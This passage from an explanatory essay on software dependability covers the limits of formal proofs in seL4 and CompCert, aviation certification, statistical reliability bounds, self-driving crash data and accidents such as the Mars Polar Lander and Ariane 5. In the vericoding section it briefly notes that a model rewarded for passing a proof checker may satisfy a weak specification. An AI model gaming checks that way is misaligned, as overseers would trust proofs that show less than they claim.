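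seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains, and the table summarises the main items.

| Part of the system | Status |
|---|---|
| C code does what the specification requires | Proved |
| Compiled program matches the C code | Proved by automatic tools, on supported processors |
| Kernel's own view of memory while it runs | Proved, but from conditions that people had to list correctly |
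| About 340 lines of assembly code (on Arm) | Assumed correct |
| Management of caches and address translation | Assumed correct |
| About 1,200 lines of boot code | Assumed correct |
| Devices that write directly to memory | Assumed absent or well behaved |
| Leaks of secrets through timing | Outside the proof |
| Processor | Assumed to match its formal description |

The proofs also apply only to certain configurations. As of March 2026 they covered seL4 running on a single processor core, which excludes most modern servers. Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that "verified" does not mean zero bugs.

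Heiser wrote that verification leaves "no kernel exceptions, crashes or other undefined behavior". Four months later, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) announced a fix for a critical fault, present in every earlier version, that could crash the kernel, including in verified configurations. On some 32-bit Arm processors, a program with enough privileges could keep an out-of-date token for a block of memory that was no longer mapped. If the program then requested cache maintenance on that block, the kernel did not check whether the block was still mapped, and the whole system crashed.

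The theorem still held because correct cache management was one of its assumptions, but that assumption was false. People had reviewed the cache code by hand, as the foundation says it does for unproved parts, and missed the fault. Heiser's sentence is therefore true only when the theorem's assumptions are listed with it, although his article mentions elsewhere that there are assumptions.

Other recent faults lay outside the proofs. The same release fixed a flaw that let a malicious virtual machine, with help from the program managing it, run its own code inside the kernel, but only in unverified configurations. seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) fixed another kernel crash that occurred only in unverified configurations. For version 17.0.0, the developers audited the code that the proofs leave out and fixed several problems that Anthropic had reported. This is reasonable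 evidence that the proof works where it applies, and reviewers can use it to decide which code to check.

The bottom layer, hardware, is the hardest to check. Coopersmith (2026), an Oracle engineer writing on a security mailing list, gave the examples of Spectre and Meltdown, processor flaws that let one program read another's secrets. Formal proofs did not defend against them because the proofs relied on models that excluded some of the chips' actual behaviour. Even a perfect kernel on a perfect chip would have delivered the Cursor bot's false email as written, because seL4's specification does not cover whether a message is true.

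### Testing a verified compiler

CompCert is a C compiler developed by Xavier Leroy and colleagues at the French research institute Inria. It has been proved to produce assembly code that behaves as the source program requires. The theorem applies only if CompCert succeeds in producing assembly code and the source program does nothing that C leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. A version of CompCert that crashed on every input would therefore satisfy the theorem, because it would never produce wrong code. In 2011 the proof did not cover the parser, which reads the text of the program, or the assembler and linker, which turn assembly code into a finished file. The guarantee also depended on the proof checker and the ordinary compiler used to build CompCert working correctly.

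That year Yang, Chen and colleagues published *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, which tested CompCert alongside unverified compilers. Their tool, Csmith, generated random C programs that avoided undefined behaviour. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the executables and compared the outputs. A compiler that disagreed with the majority was probably wrong. They saw no case in which most of the compilers gave the same wrong result, so voting worked better here than the experiments on independently written programs might suggest.

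"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that uncovered more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler tested, including CompCert, crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. CompCert's wrong-code bugs came from the unverified code that prepared programs for its verified part. The testing also showed that CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor omitted the limit on the size of a number inside one instruction. CompCert could therefore emit an invalid instruction, which the assembler then rejected.

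Csmith, a tool that tests compilers with randomly generated C programs, found no wrong-code bugs in the verified middle of CompCert, where the compiler optimises the program, after about six years of processor time. The same method found bugs in that part of every other compiler tested, so this may be the best experimental evidence for formal verification. The evidence still comes from testing, however, and Csmith left out some features of C, including floating-point numbers and recursion.

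Leroy's group later verified the parser as well. Most software, including most of what serves AI models, still goes through compilers that lack such a proof and still make mistakes. The seL4 release of July 2026 also dealt with a case in which version 14.2 of GCC, a standard C compiler, mistranslated one of the kernel's system calls.

### Where proved code meets everything else

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues looked for bugs in three verified distributed systems, research prototypes whose developers had proved that they behaved correctly. A distributed system runs on several machines that have to stay consistent even if messages go missing or a machine crashes. Its protocols, the rules for exchanging messages, are notoriously hard to get right.

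Fonseca and colleagues read the code, tested it and found 16 bugs. None was in the protocols. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified program to the network, the disk and the operating system. In one system, a crash while a server was updating its saved state could lose data. Three bugs were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. Some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients. The researchers then built a testing toolkit aimed at the boundaries between verified and unverified parts, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. Testing therefore complements proof, because tests are good at finding false assumptions, while a proof is good at covering cases nobody thought to test.

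A similar dispute arose in 2026 over libcrux, a library of verified cryptographic code. Symbolic Software (2026) reported two bugs in the library's mathematical specification of ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on secret keys, and one in a correctness proof that the documentation described as complete. Responding to earlier reports, CE Labs had attributed one bug to a fallback for a platform-specific instruction and another to an unverified wrapper around proved code. This is one side's account, but if it is right, the specification bugs are more worrying than a wrapper that is visibly outside the proof, because code can be proved to match a wrong specification and still behave wrongly.

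AI is greatly reducing the effort needed to produce proofs of this kind. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Bursuc and colleagues gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with machine-checked proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, where an automatic prover fills in much of the proof, but on only 27% in Lean, where the author has to write more of it. Models have improved a great deal since. A September 2026 talk at the seL4 Summit on verification in industry described the barriers to using formal methods as "falling fast".

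A proof checker applies the same test whoever wrote the proof, so a proof by an AI system is as good as one by a person. But the benchmark supplied the specifications, and Fonseca's team found the faults in specifications, tools and connecting code, not in the part with the difficult proofs. Making proofs easier to produce will help most by allowing the theorem to cover more of that connecting code. People will still have to read the specification, perhaps more carefully than before, because a weak specification is easier to satisfy, and rewarding a model for passing the checker encourages it to take the easier route.

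### Certification without a failure rate

Regulators have to decide whether an airliner may fly even though very little of its software has a proof like seL4's. The best-known target for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this target does not cover software faults. Statistical testing cannot demonstrate such a low failure rate for a program in any practical amount of time.

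Regulators rely instead on evidence about how developers built and checked the software. DO-178C, the main standard for software on aircraft, sorts programs into five levels by the harm a failure could cause. Developers must meet 71 objectives at Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, and 26 at Level D, where the effect would be minor. The objectives include tracing every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. At the higher levels, someone other than the author must do much of the checking. The standard states that a software level does not imply a failure rate.

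Level A also requires a demanding form of test coverage called modified condition/decision coverage. For each condition in a decision, the tests must show that changing this condition alone can change the outcome. Suppose an alarm sounds if *A* and *B* are both true, or if *C* is true. There are eight combinations of the three conditions, but four well-chosen tests are enough:

| *A* | *B* | *C* | Alarm |
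|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | yes |
| false | true | false | no |
| true | false | false | no |
| true | false | true | yes |

The first and second rows show that *A* matters, the first and third that *B* does, and the third and fourth that *C* does. Testing this way makes it hard to overlook a condition in the code, but it cannot reveal one that the programmer forgot to write.

Jackson criticised the same rule in the standard's predecessor, DO-178B, as extremely costly and of unproven benefit. The National Research Council objected more broadly that, although good practice tends to produce better software, the link is too weak to serve as evidence that a particular program is dependable. A factory's process predicts the quality of its products because the factory makes the same thing thousands of times, but software teams rarely build the same program twice. The council wanted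 developers to argue directly from the properties of the finished system.

Software has caused few airliner accidents, which counts in favour of the certification regime. But the record doesn't show which of the 71 objectives in DO-178C contributed to this, or how much is due to experienced teams, cautious designs and pilots who can take over. The industry has begun to allow more direct evidence. A supplement to the standard now lets developers replace some tests with formal proofs, provided they justify the assumptions behind them.

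## How much failure-free use a number requires

A short calculation shows how much failure-free use is needed to support a given failure rate, and why testing cannot show that aircraft software meets its target. The calculation applies to programs and trained models as well as hardware, as long as its assumptions hold.

### From a clean record to a bound

Suppose a system fails each demand with probability *p*, independently of the others. It then gets through *n* demands without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is large, a long clean record is unlikely, so a clean record is evidence against large values of *p*. The usual 95% standard rules out every value that would have given the record less than a 5% chance. Setting (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> equal to 0.05 gives the largest value left:

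$$p_{max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 100 demands without a failure, the exact bound is 2.95% and the approximation gives 3%. The two get closer as *n* grows.

To support the limit of one failure in 1,000 demands at Sizewell B, testers would need 2,995 consecutive failure-free demands. A function at the strictest safety integrity level, SIL 4, would need about 30,000. Such a run gives an upper bound on the failure rate, not an estimate of it, because a program that fails once in 10,000 demands would still pass all 2,995 tests about three times in four.

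Each failure during the test makes the requirement longer.

| Failures seen | 95% upper bound | Demands needed to support 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.8/*n* | 7,800 |

### What breaks the arithmetic

The formula treats each demand as new information. Suppose 3,000 test demands consist of 300 situations, each repeated ten times with trivial changes. A program that handles one version of a situation will probably handle the other nine, so the test provides little more evidence than 300 distinct demands would. This raises the bound from 0.1% to close to 1%.

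The test demands also have to come from the operational profile. Suppose a program always fails on one kind of input, which makes up 1 in 10,000 test demands but 1 in 100 demands in real use. The program has a 74% chance of passing 3,000 tests. If it passes, the testers would report an upper bound of 0.1% on its failure rate, when the rate in real use is 1%.

An unreliable oracle weakens the result in a similar way. If it misses half of all failures at random, the bound doubles. If it can never detect a certain kind of failure, perhaps because the testers and the programmers misread the requirement in the same way, no number of tests will bound how often that kind occurs. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that cheap computing now lets engineers run very many simulated tests. Doubts about the oracle and the test equipment then limit confidence,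 and further tests do not remove them.

Finally, a record of failure-free use applies only to the version that produced it. A fix can introduce a fault much worse than the one it removes, and in their 1993 paper on very high dependability Littlewood and Strigini point out that the possible increase in unreliability has no upper limit. They see only one way to gain confidence in a fix, which is to run the new version for a long time without a failure caused by the fix. Retraining a model is a more drastic change than a typical fix because it can alter many of the weights at once, so it is harder to argue that the old record still applies.

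### One failure in a billion hours

For a system in continuous use, failure-free operation is counted in hours instead of demands. If the failure rate *λ* is constant, setting the survival probability *e*<sup>−*λT*</sup> to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on *λ* of about 3/*T* after *T* hours without a failure. To show at that confidence level that the rate is at most one per billion hours, testers need about three billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years. With a thousand copies running at once, they would need 340 years.

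The target has a sensible origin, though it sounds extravagant. According to Littlewood and Strigini, it gives a fleet of 1,000 aircraft a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft contains many systems that could cause one.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider and reject the main shortcuts for avoiding this wait. The simplest is to test more copies. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, they calculate that a single copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure, and that 10,000 copies would still take 114 years to produce one. In their experience, the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies.

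Another shortcut is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to data from six experimental programs, assumed it would continue indefinitely, and calculated how long the last bug that needed fixing would take to appear. The answers ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Adding independently written versions still leaves the rate of joint failures to be established. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failures. An engineer who concluded from this that the versions were independent would put the joint failure rate at about one in 10 billion hours, which is a thousand times too low.

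Butler and Finelli allow an exception. A system that receives one input a day, and that testers can check ten times a second, would need only about 1.3 years of testing to reach the same target. An emergency shutdown system that rarely has to act is much closer to this case than a flight controller, which processes ten or more inputs every second.

Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by treating probability as a degree of belief. An assessor starts with a prior, which describes what they believe about the failure rate before testing, and updates it with the test results. If the assessor starts with no opinion and then sees *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without a failure, the chance of a further *t* hours without one is

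$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running for 1,000 more, and only about a one-in-a-million chance of running for a billion. Very reliable software can still exist. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. But people learned this by using many switches, and a regulator has to decide before use begins.

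Engineers can instead design the plant or vehicle so that its safety doesn't depend on such a number. Guidelines for British nuclear power at the time advised against assuming a failure probability below one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software, so any further reduction in risk had to come from separate safety mechanisms.

Twenty years later, Littlewood and Strigini still held that the basic message was valid. Requirements had become stricter in some places, including a proposed British reactor whose protection system was to fail no more than once in a billion demands. They also corrected a common misreading, that they had proposed a fixed limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands on the reliability that can be shown. That reliability depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence required, and it changes as testing gets cheaper.

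### What earlier evidence can add

The 3/*n* bound is based only on the test. Engineers usually also know who wrote the program, how simple it is, whether anyone has proved part of it correct, and how similar programs have performed. An obvious reply to the pessimists is to include this knowledge in the prior.

The difficulty is that the conclusion then depends heavily on the prior. Littlewood and Strigini describe an assessor who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only a thousand. The assessor essentially has to believe the million-hour figure before testing, because the test adds almost no evidence for it.

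A development method's good record gives only modest support for such a belief. If a method has produced ultra-reliable programs in *n* attempts out of *n*, and the assessor had no earlier opinion of it, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes this is 92%. The calculation also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones and that somebody knows the ten programs were ultra-reliable, which would have taken a very long record of use to establish.

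#### Conservative Bayesian inference

A full prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few engineers could defend one in such detail. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the part they can defend, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior consistent with it.

Suppose the requirement is a failure probability of at most *r*, and the assessor is willing to say only that it is below some smaller value *ε* with probability *θ*. The least favourable prior puts the whole of *θ* exactly at *ε*, which gives a good system the smallest possible chance of a clean record. It puts the rest just above *r*, where an unacceptable system is hardest to detect. After *n* demands without failure, the probability that the system meets the requirement is therefore at least

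$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-r)^n}$$

The table shows how many failure-free demands an assessor needs to be 95% sure that the chance of failure per demand is no more than 1 in 1,000, depending on how strongly the assessor already believed it was below 1 in 10,000.

| Prior belief | Clean demands needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 75% | 2,050 |
| 90% | 830 |
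| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who is 90% sure beforehand needs less than a third of the 2,995 demands that the plain bound requires. A prior belief of 50% doesn't reduce the number, because the calculation uses very conservative assumptions for everything the assessor left unspecified. The last row calls for caution, because an assessor who is already 95% sure needs no testing. The method prevents the unspecified part of the prior from making the system look better than it is, but it cannot show whether the specified part is justified.

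Prior confidence also helps little with the most extreme targets. For a target of one failure per billion hours, an assessor who starts 90% sure that the rate is ten times better than the target still needs about 830 million failure-free hours, or 95,000 years.

#### The probability that there are no faults

Unlike a physical part that wears out, a program can also be free of faults altogether. If an assessor gives this a probability of *θ*, the chance of failure-free use is at least *θ*, however long the use lasts.

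The fleet of 1,000 aircraft would fly about 100 million hours in 30 years. After 10,000 failure-free hours of testing, an assessor with no prior opinion would give the software about a 1 in 10,000 chance of lasting that long without a failure. An assessor who was 90% sure that it had no relevant faults would give it at least a 90% chance. The billion-hour target implies about the same chance, but this assessor doesn't have to claim a tiny failure rate.

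The argument also suits the evidence engineers have. Littlewood and Strigini observe that good development practice aims to avoid and remove faults, so it supports a claim that a program may have none. It doesn't directly support a claim that any remaining faults cause fewer than some number of failures an hour. The same is true of proofs. A proof that turns out to contain a mistake gives no information about how often the program fails.

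Anyone who uses the argument has to justify the 90%, and "no faults" has to mean none in the specification either. The natural evidence would be a record of how often "proved" properties later turned out to be false. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting this data. seL4 and the verified distributed systems provide some evidence, but a handful of well-known projects is a poor basis for a percentage.

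This reply is of almost no use for learned behaviour. A small shutdown program could plausibly have no faults, but once a chatbot has given one wrong answer, the probability that it never gives wrong answers is zero. Assessors of trained models must therefore rely mostly on counting failures in use, and the best records of such failures are for self-driving cars.

### Miles without a driver

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the failure-free bound to road deaths. The American rate was about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance self-driving cars would have to cover without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no more deadly than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover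 that distance.

Cars exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of passing this test by covering the distance without a death, and cars twice as safe would have a 22% chance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, or driving 8.8 billion miles at the human death rate.

Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, has nearly reached the first of these distances. It reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company considers this mileage too small for a meaningful comparison of fatal crashes and does not publish them as a separate category, so this is not the demonstration that Kalra and Paddock described. Waymo compares more frequent events instead. The crash counts below are derived from its published differences and percentages, and the intervals are exact Poisson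 intervals calculated from those counts, treating the human rate as known.

| Crash outcome | Waymo | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The human rates come from police-reported crashes in the same counties, excluding freeways. Because crash rates vary a good deal within a city, Waymo weights them towards the districts where its cars drive most. It has no data to adjust for time of day. It counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, from reports that federal regulators require, and publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis.

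The figure for all injuries also includes a correction for the 32% of human injury crashes that drivers are thought not to report to the police. Without it, the reduction would still be about 74%, rather than 82%. The reduction also varies by crash type. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected, but 88 front-to-rear crashes, compared with 169 expected.

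#### An outside comparison

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, took a different approach to unreported crashes. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated vehicles between 2021 and 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22%.

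That left 64 Waymo crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. The ratio is 0.32, with a 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.40. For crashes with non-fatal injuries, it is 0.19, with an interval of 0.11 to 0.32. Nearly half of the 64 cars had nobody inside, which explains part of the difference in injuries.

The researchers' judgement is the oracle here, and they acknowledge that it is subjective. As a check, they looked for mentions of police involvement in the crash reports and found them for 68% of the crashes they had called reportable and 16% of those they had excluded. The interval of 0.25 to 0.40 allows for chance in the number of crashes, but not for mistakes in classifying them.

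Insurance claims are another oracle, one that depends on people asking for money. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Property-damage claims were 88% lower than for the overall driving population, and bodily-injury claims were 92% lower. Compared with drivers of recent cars with modern safety aids, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Three very different ways of counting all show a large reduction, and their agreement is better evidence than any of the intervals alone.

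There is much less evidence on deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes in the 50 million miles. Human drivers in their data were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so at that rate they would have about a one-in-three chance of having no fatal crashes over the same distance. The 3/*n* bound gives 6 per 100 million miles, well above the human rate. Showing that the cars had a lower rate than human drivers would take about 136 million miles without a fatal crash.

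#### Which cars, and where

These results are for one company's cars in particular places. Waymo's crash rate in the institute's study was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, although that figure is based on two crashes. Teoh and colleagues warn that the findings may not hold in cities Waymo enters later, or for other companies.

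Nobody can run the same comparison for other companies, because they publish little or no mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) includes every company that files federal crash reports, but without mileage it can compare only the mix of crash types, not crash rates.

Waymo's totals also combine many versions of its software. The company defends this as common practice in vehicle safety research and says that dividing the miles would leave too few for each version. Both points are fair, but the combined record describes the fleet's past performance, not that of the version now on the road. Waymo (2026) had reported more than 220 million miles by the end of March, so the fleet added about 50 million in the next three months. A version that drove all of those miles without a fatal crash would again support an upper bound no lower than 6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Waymo relies on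 a separate assessment of each new release before putting it into service.

#### A trend that disappeared

Crash counts become more informative over time only if analysts allow for clustering. In September 2026 Pan and colleagues reanalysed 479 disengagements (exits from autonomous mode) at four companies in California from 2017 to 2019. They used a Poisson model, in which events occur independently at a rate that depends on the miles driven and changes steadily from month to month.

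In this model Waymo's disengagements per mile fell by about 2% a month. The estimated slope was −0.021 with a standard error of 0.011, a weak trend because the 95% interval just included zero. But Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would. This overdispersion may arise because bad months cluster or because the company changes its cars or routes. Allowing for it raised the standard error to 0.016 and left no clear sign of improvement. Pan and colleagues recommend that Waymo's assessors keep monitoring instead of reporting progress.

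The improvements at Cruise and Pony AI, about 7% and 14% a month, remained after the same correction. Four years after Cruise's period of clear improvement, however, one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, and the company stopped driverless operation.

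## System failures in which every component works

Failure rates, proofs and clean test records usually cover one part or program at a time, but some accidents happen even though every part meets its specification. Engineers call the behaviour behind these accidents emergent, meaning that it arises from how parts interact with each other and their surroundings, and that no single part has it. A traffic jam, for example, can form even when every car in it works properly. AI researchers also use "emergent" in a different sense, for abilities that appear as models grow larger.

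### Reliable parts, unsafe system

Nancy Leveson, who ran the 1986 experiment with John Knight on independently written programs, has built a theory of accidents around failures in which every component works. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) she argues that safety is a property of the whole system, whereas reliability can be a property of a single part. An engineer can show on a test bench that a valve is reliable, but not that it is safe, because the harm it can do depends on what it is connected to.

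Reliability and safety can conflict. Thicker walls make a pressure tank more reliable because it bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure is higher and the damage may be worse. Christian Kästner's textbook chapter *Safety* uses the same example and notes that a relief valve can make a tank with thinner, less reliable walls safe. People can also be unreliable but safe. Leveson notes that plant operators have prevented accidents by ignoring the written procedure, while at Three Mile Island the operators contributed to the accident by following their training.

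Leveson distinguishes accidents that start with a broken part from "component interaction accidents", in which every part meets its requirements but the combination is dangerous. Better parts and backup parts help prevent only the first kind. Her leading example of the second kind is a spacecraft.

### Mars Polar Lander

On 3 December 1999 the Mars Polar Lander turned its antenna away from Earth, as planned, to enter the Martian atmosphere, and never made contact again. Investigators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission for NASA, had little doubt that the engines shut down too early (*Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander*, 2000). They could not rule out every other cause because the lander sent no data during its descent.

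Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of the first foot touching the ground, or the lander might tip over. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and treated two "touchdown" readings in a row as a landing.

The legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, and the jolt made the sensors signal touchdown for a moment. In tests the false signal lasted 5 to 33 milliseconds on average. A signal of 20 milliseconds or more always covers two readings, and one shorter than 10 never does. In between it depends on timing, so a 16-millisecond signal would cover two readings about 60% of the time. JPL reconstructed what probably followed:

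1. During the jolt, the software took two "touchdown" readings from a leg and set a stored marker for that leg to "landed".
2. The leg settled and its sensor went back to reading "not landed", but the software never reset the marker.
3. At 40 metres the software checked for sensors stuck on "touchdown". The sensor now read correctly, so it passed.
4. The marker showed "landed", the sensor counted as healthy and the software now had permission to stop the engines, so it stopped them.
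5. The lander, already descending at 13 metres per second, fell the remaining distance and hit the ground at about 22 metres per second, or 50 miles per hour.

| Part | What it had to do | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Leg sensors | Signal when a foot touches the ground | Also signalled briefly as the legs unfolded, which the engineers who tested them knew |
| Sensor check | Reject any sensor that reads "touchdown" at 40 metres | Passed a sensor that by then read correctly |
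| Landing software | Report a landing after two readings in a row from a healthy sensor | Reported one, using readings taken at 1,500 metres |
| Engines | Stop on command | Stopped |

The missing requirement had been in the system-level requirements, which stated that use of the sensor data should not begin until 12 metres above the surface, a height the team later changed to 40 metres. It was meant to guard against false signals but did not mention them. Engineers left it out when they carried the system requirements over into the software requirements. The testers checked the software against its written requirements, so they never tested for the omitted one.

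The omission was dangerous because another requirement made the software start reading the sensors well before landing. The early start was meant to keep the processor's workload steady, a precaution learned on earlier missions.

Various people knew parts of the problem. A leg test on 16 June 1997 revealed the false signals, but two weeks later the landing code was reviewed without the engineer responsible for the sensors. A year after that, a leg test with the flight software running might have exposed the fault, but a mistake in a drawing had left the sensors miswired. Technicians corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test. No one found the fault until an engineer testing the next lander pressed the "touchdown" button too early, released it, and was surprised when the engines later cut out. Programmers fixed it by adding one line of code that reset the marker.

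### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the failure began in a unit that measured the rocket's position and movement and ran software almost unchanged from the smaller Ariane 4.

One routine in this unit aligned its instruments before launch. It had no use after lift-off, but on Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds so that the launch crew could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and did not need the feature, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would share the same software.

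The routine converted a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, whose maximum value is 32,767. The programmers had identified seven variables that might overflow in such conversions. To keep the computer's workload below 80%, they protected only four, reasoning that the other three, including this one, were physically limited or had a wide margin. That was true of Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast, and the number overflowed.

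| Part | What it had to do | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment routine | Keep running for about 40 seconds after lift-off | Kept running, and met a number too large to convert |
| Backup measuring unit | Report any software error and shut down | Shut down |
| Active measuring unit | The same | Shut down about 0.05 seconds later and sent out diagnostic data |
| Main computer | Steer by the active unit, and switch to the backup if the active unit fails | Had no working backup, and steered by the diagnostic data |
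| Self-destruct system | Destroy the rocket if it breaks up | Destroyed it |

The main computer treated diagnostic data as flight data and swung the nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that had not happened. Of the parts in the table, its behaviour is the hardest to call correct.

The Ariane 5 project's partners had agreed to leave the rocket's trajectory data out of the measuring unit's requirements, so nobody tested the unit against it. The engineers had planned to include the real units in simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 they decided to use software stand-ins, partly because the units were already fully qualified on their own.

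Shutting down on any error was also a requirement. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board blamed a culture that dealt only with random hardware failures. For those, it makes sense to shut down a faulty unit and switch to its twin. Here both units were healthy and ran the same code, so both shut down under this rule.

### The case for calling them component failures

One obvious objection to Leveson is that "every component worked" depends on a generous definition of working. She judges a part against its stated requirements, whereas Avižienis and colleagues judge a service against its purpose. By their standard, the landing software failed because of a fault in its specification. The Ariane board likewise attributed the loss to "specification and design errors in the software" of the measuring unit, and did not mention emergent behaviour. On this view, the remedy is better requirements and more careful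 software engineering, and no new theory of accidents is necessary.

The lander case gives this reply some support. Leveson writes that the software performed as specified, which is true of the software requirements, but the software broke a system-level requirement, at least as JPL understood it. Even restoring the lost sentence might not have been enough. Above 40 metres the software only stored the sensors' signals and did not act on them, and a programmer could have thought that this complied.

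The reply fits the Ariane failure less well. The measuring software had worked adequately on Ariane 4 and was disastrous on Ariane 5, though almost nothing in it had changed. An engineer could not have found the mistake by examining the unit without knowing Ariane 5's flight path. The board did propose a component-level remedy, that every critical device come with a declaration of its operating limits, but somebody would still have had to compare those limits with the new rocket's flight.

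The dispute is therefore partly about the word "failure", and the critics' use of it is reasonable. Leveson's practical point holds under either definition. Neither better-made measuring units nor a third copy would have prevented the loss of Ariane 5. A failure rate measured on Ariane 4 flights would have been accurate but would not have helped predict the loss.

### How engineers look for such failures

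In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list each part of a system, the ways it can fail, and what each failure would do to the system. For Ariane, one line of such a list might read "measuring unit stops; backup takes over", which looks reassuring. For the lander, a line might read "sensor stuck on; software ignores it". Engineers tested that case, and the software handled it correctly. JPL found that this gave them some confidence in the design, but they did not test a healthy sensor that signalled briefly at the wrong moment.

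System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method based on Leveson's theory, starts from the losses that people want to avoid. Analysts name the hazards that could lead to those losses and draw the system as a set of controllers, each giving commands and receiving feedback. A controller may be a program, a person or an organisation. For every command, the analysts then ask how it could be unsafe in four ways. The lander's engine controls could give these answers:

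| How a command can be unsafe | Example from the lander |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when the system needs it | The engines keep running after touchdown and the lander tips over |
| Somebody gives it when it causes a hazard | The engines stop while the lander is still in the air |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The engines stop more than 50 milliseconds after touchdown |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Braking thrust ends before the lander has slowed down |

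The last step is to find out how each unsafe command could arise, including cases in which nothing is broken. For the second row, the analysts would ask what could make the software register a landing at altitude. This should lead them to the leg sensors, and then to a new requirement that the software ignore any reading from before the 40-metre mark.

This is easy to see in hindsight, and older methods can also work backwards from a hazard, as when engineers use a fault tree to trace the possible causes of an unwanted event. After JPL lost another Mars spacecraft in September 1999, a team of more than 50 experts drew up a fault tree for the lander's descent that included a premature touchdown signal. After receiving the manufacturer's description of the software and its testing, they were satisfied that the problem was under control. An STPA team that accepted the same description would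 have made the same mistake. A reviewer of Leveson's book in the Alignment Newsletter also found the old and new techniques fairly similar, and suspected that her criticisms applied only to very outdated practice. STPA's main advantage may be that it makes analysts examine every command, even when they don't have a broken part in mind. Kästner cautions that no hazard analysis method is guaranteed to find every hazard.

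#### A hazard with no malfunction

In the car industry, ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards that arise when the equipment works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation. The shortcoming may be in the specification or in the performance of a part such as a camera, and it causes harm only under a triggering condition. For example, a pedestrian detector may miss a person in a dark coat at night even though every chip works and the program has no bugs. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse by the driver.

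The standard divides driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers reduce the known hazardous situations by changing the design or restricting where the car may drive. They search for the unknown ones through testing and analysis. They must then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

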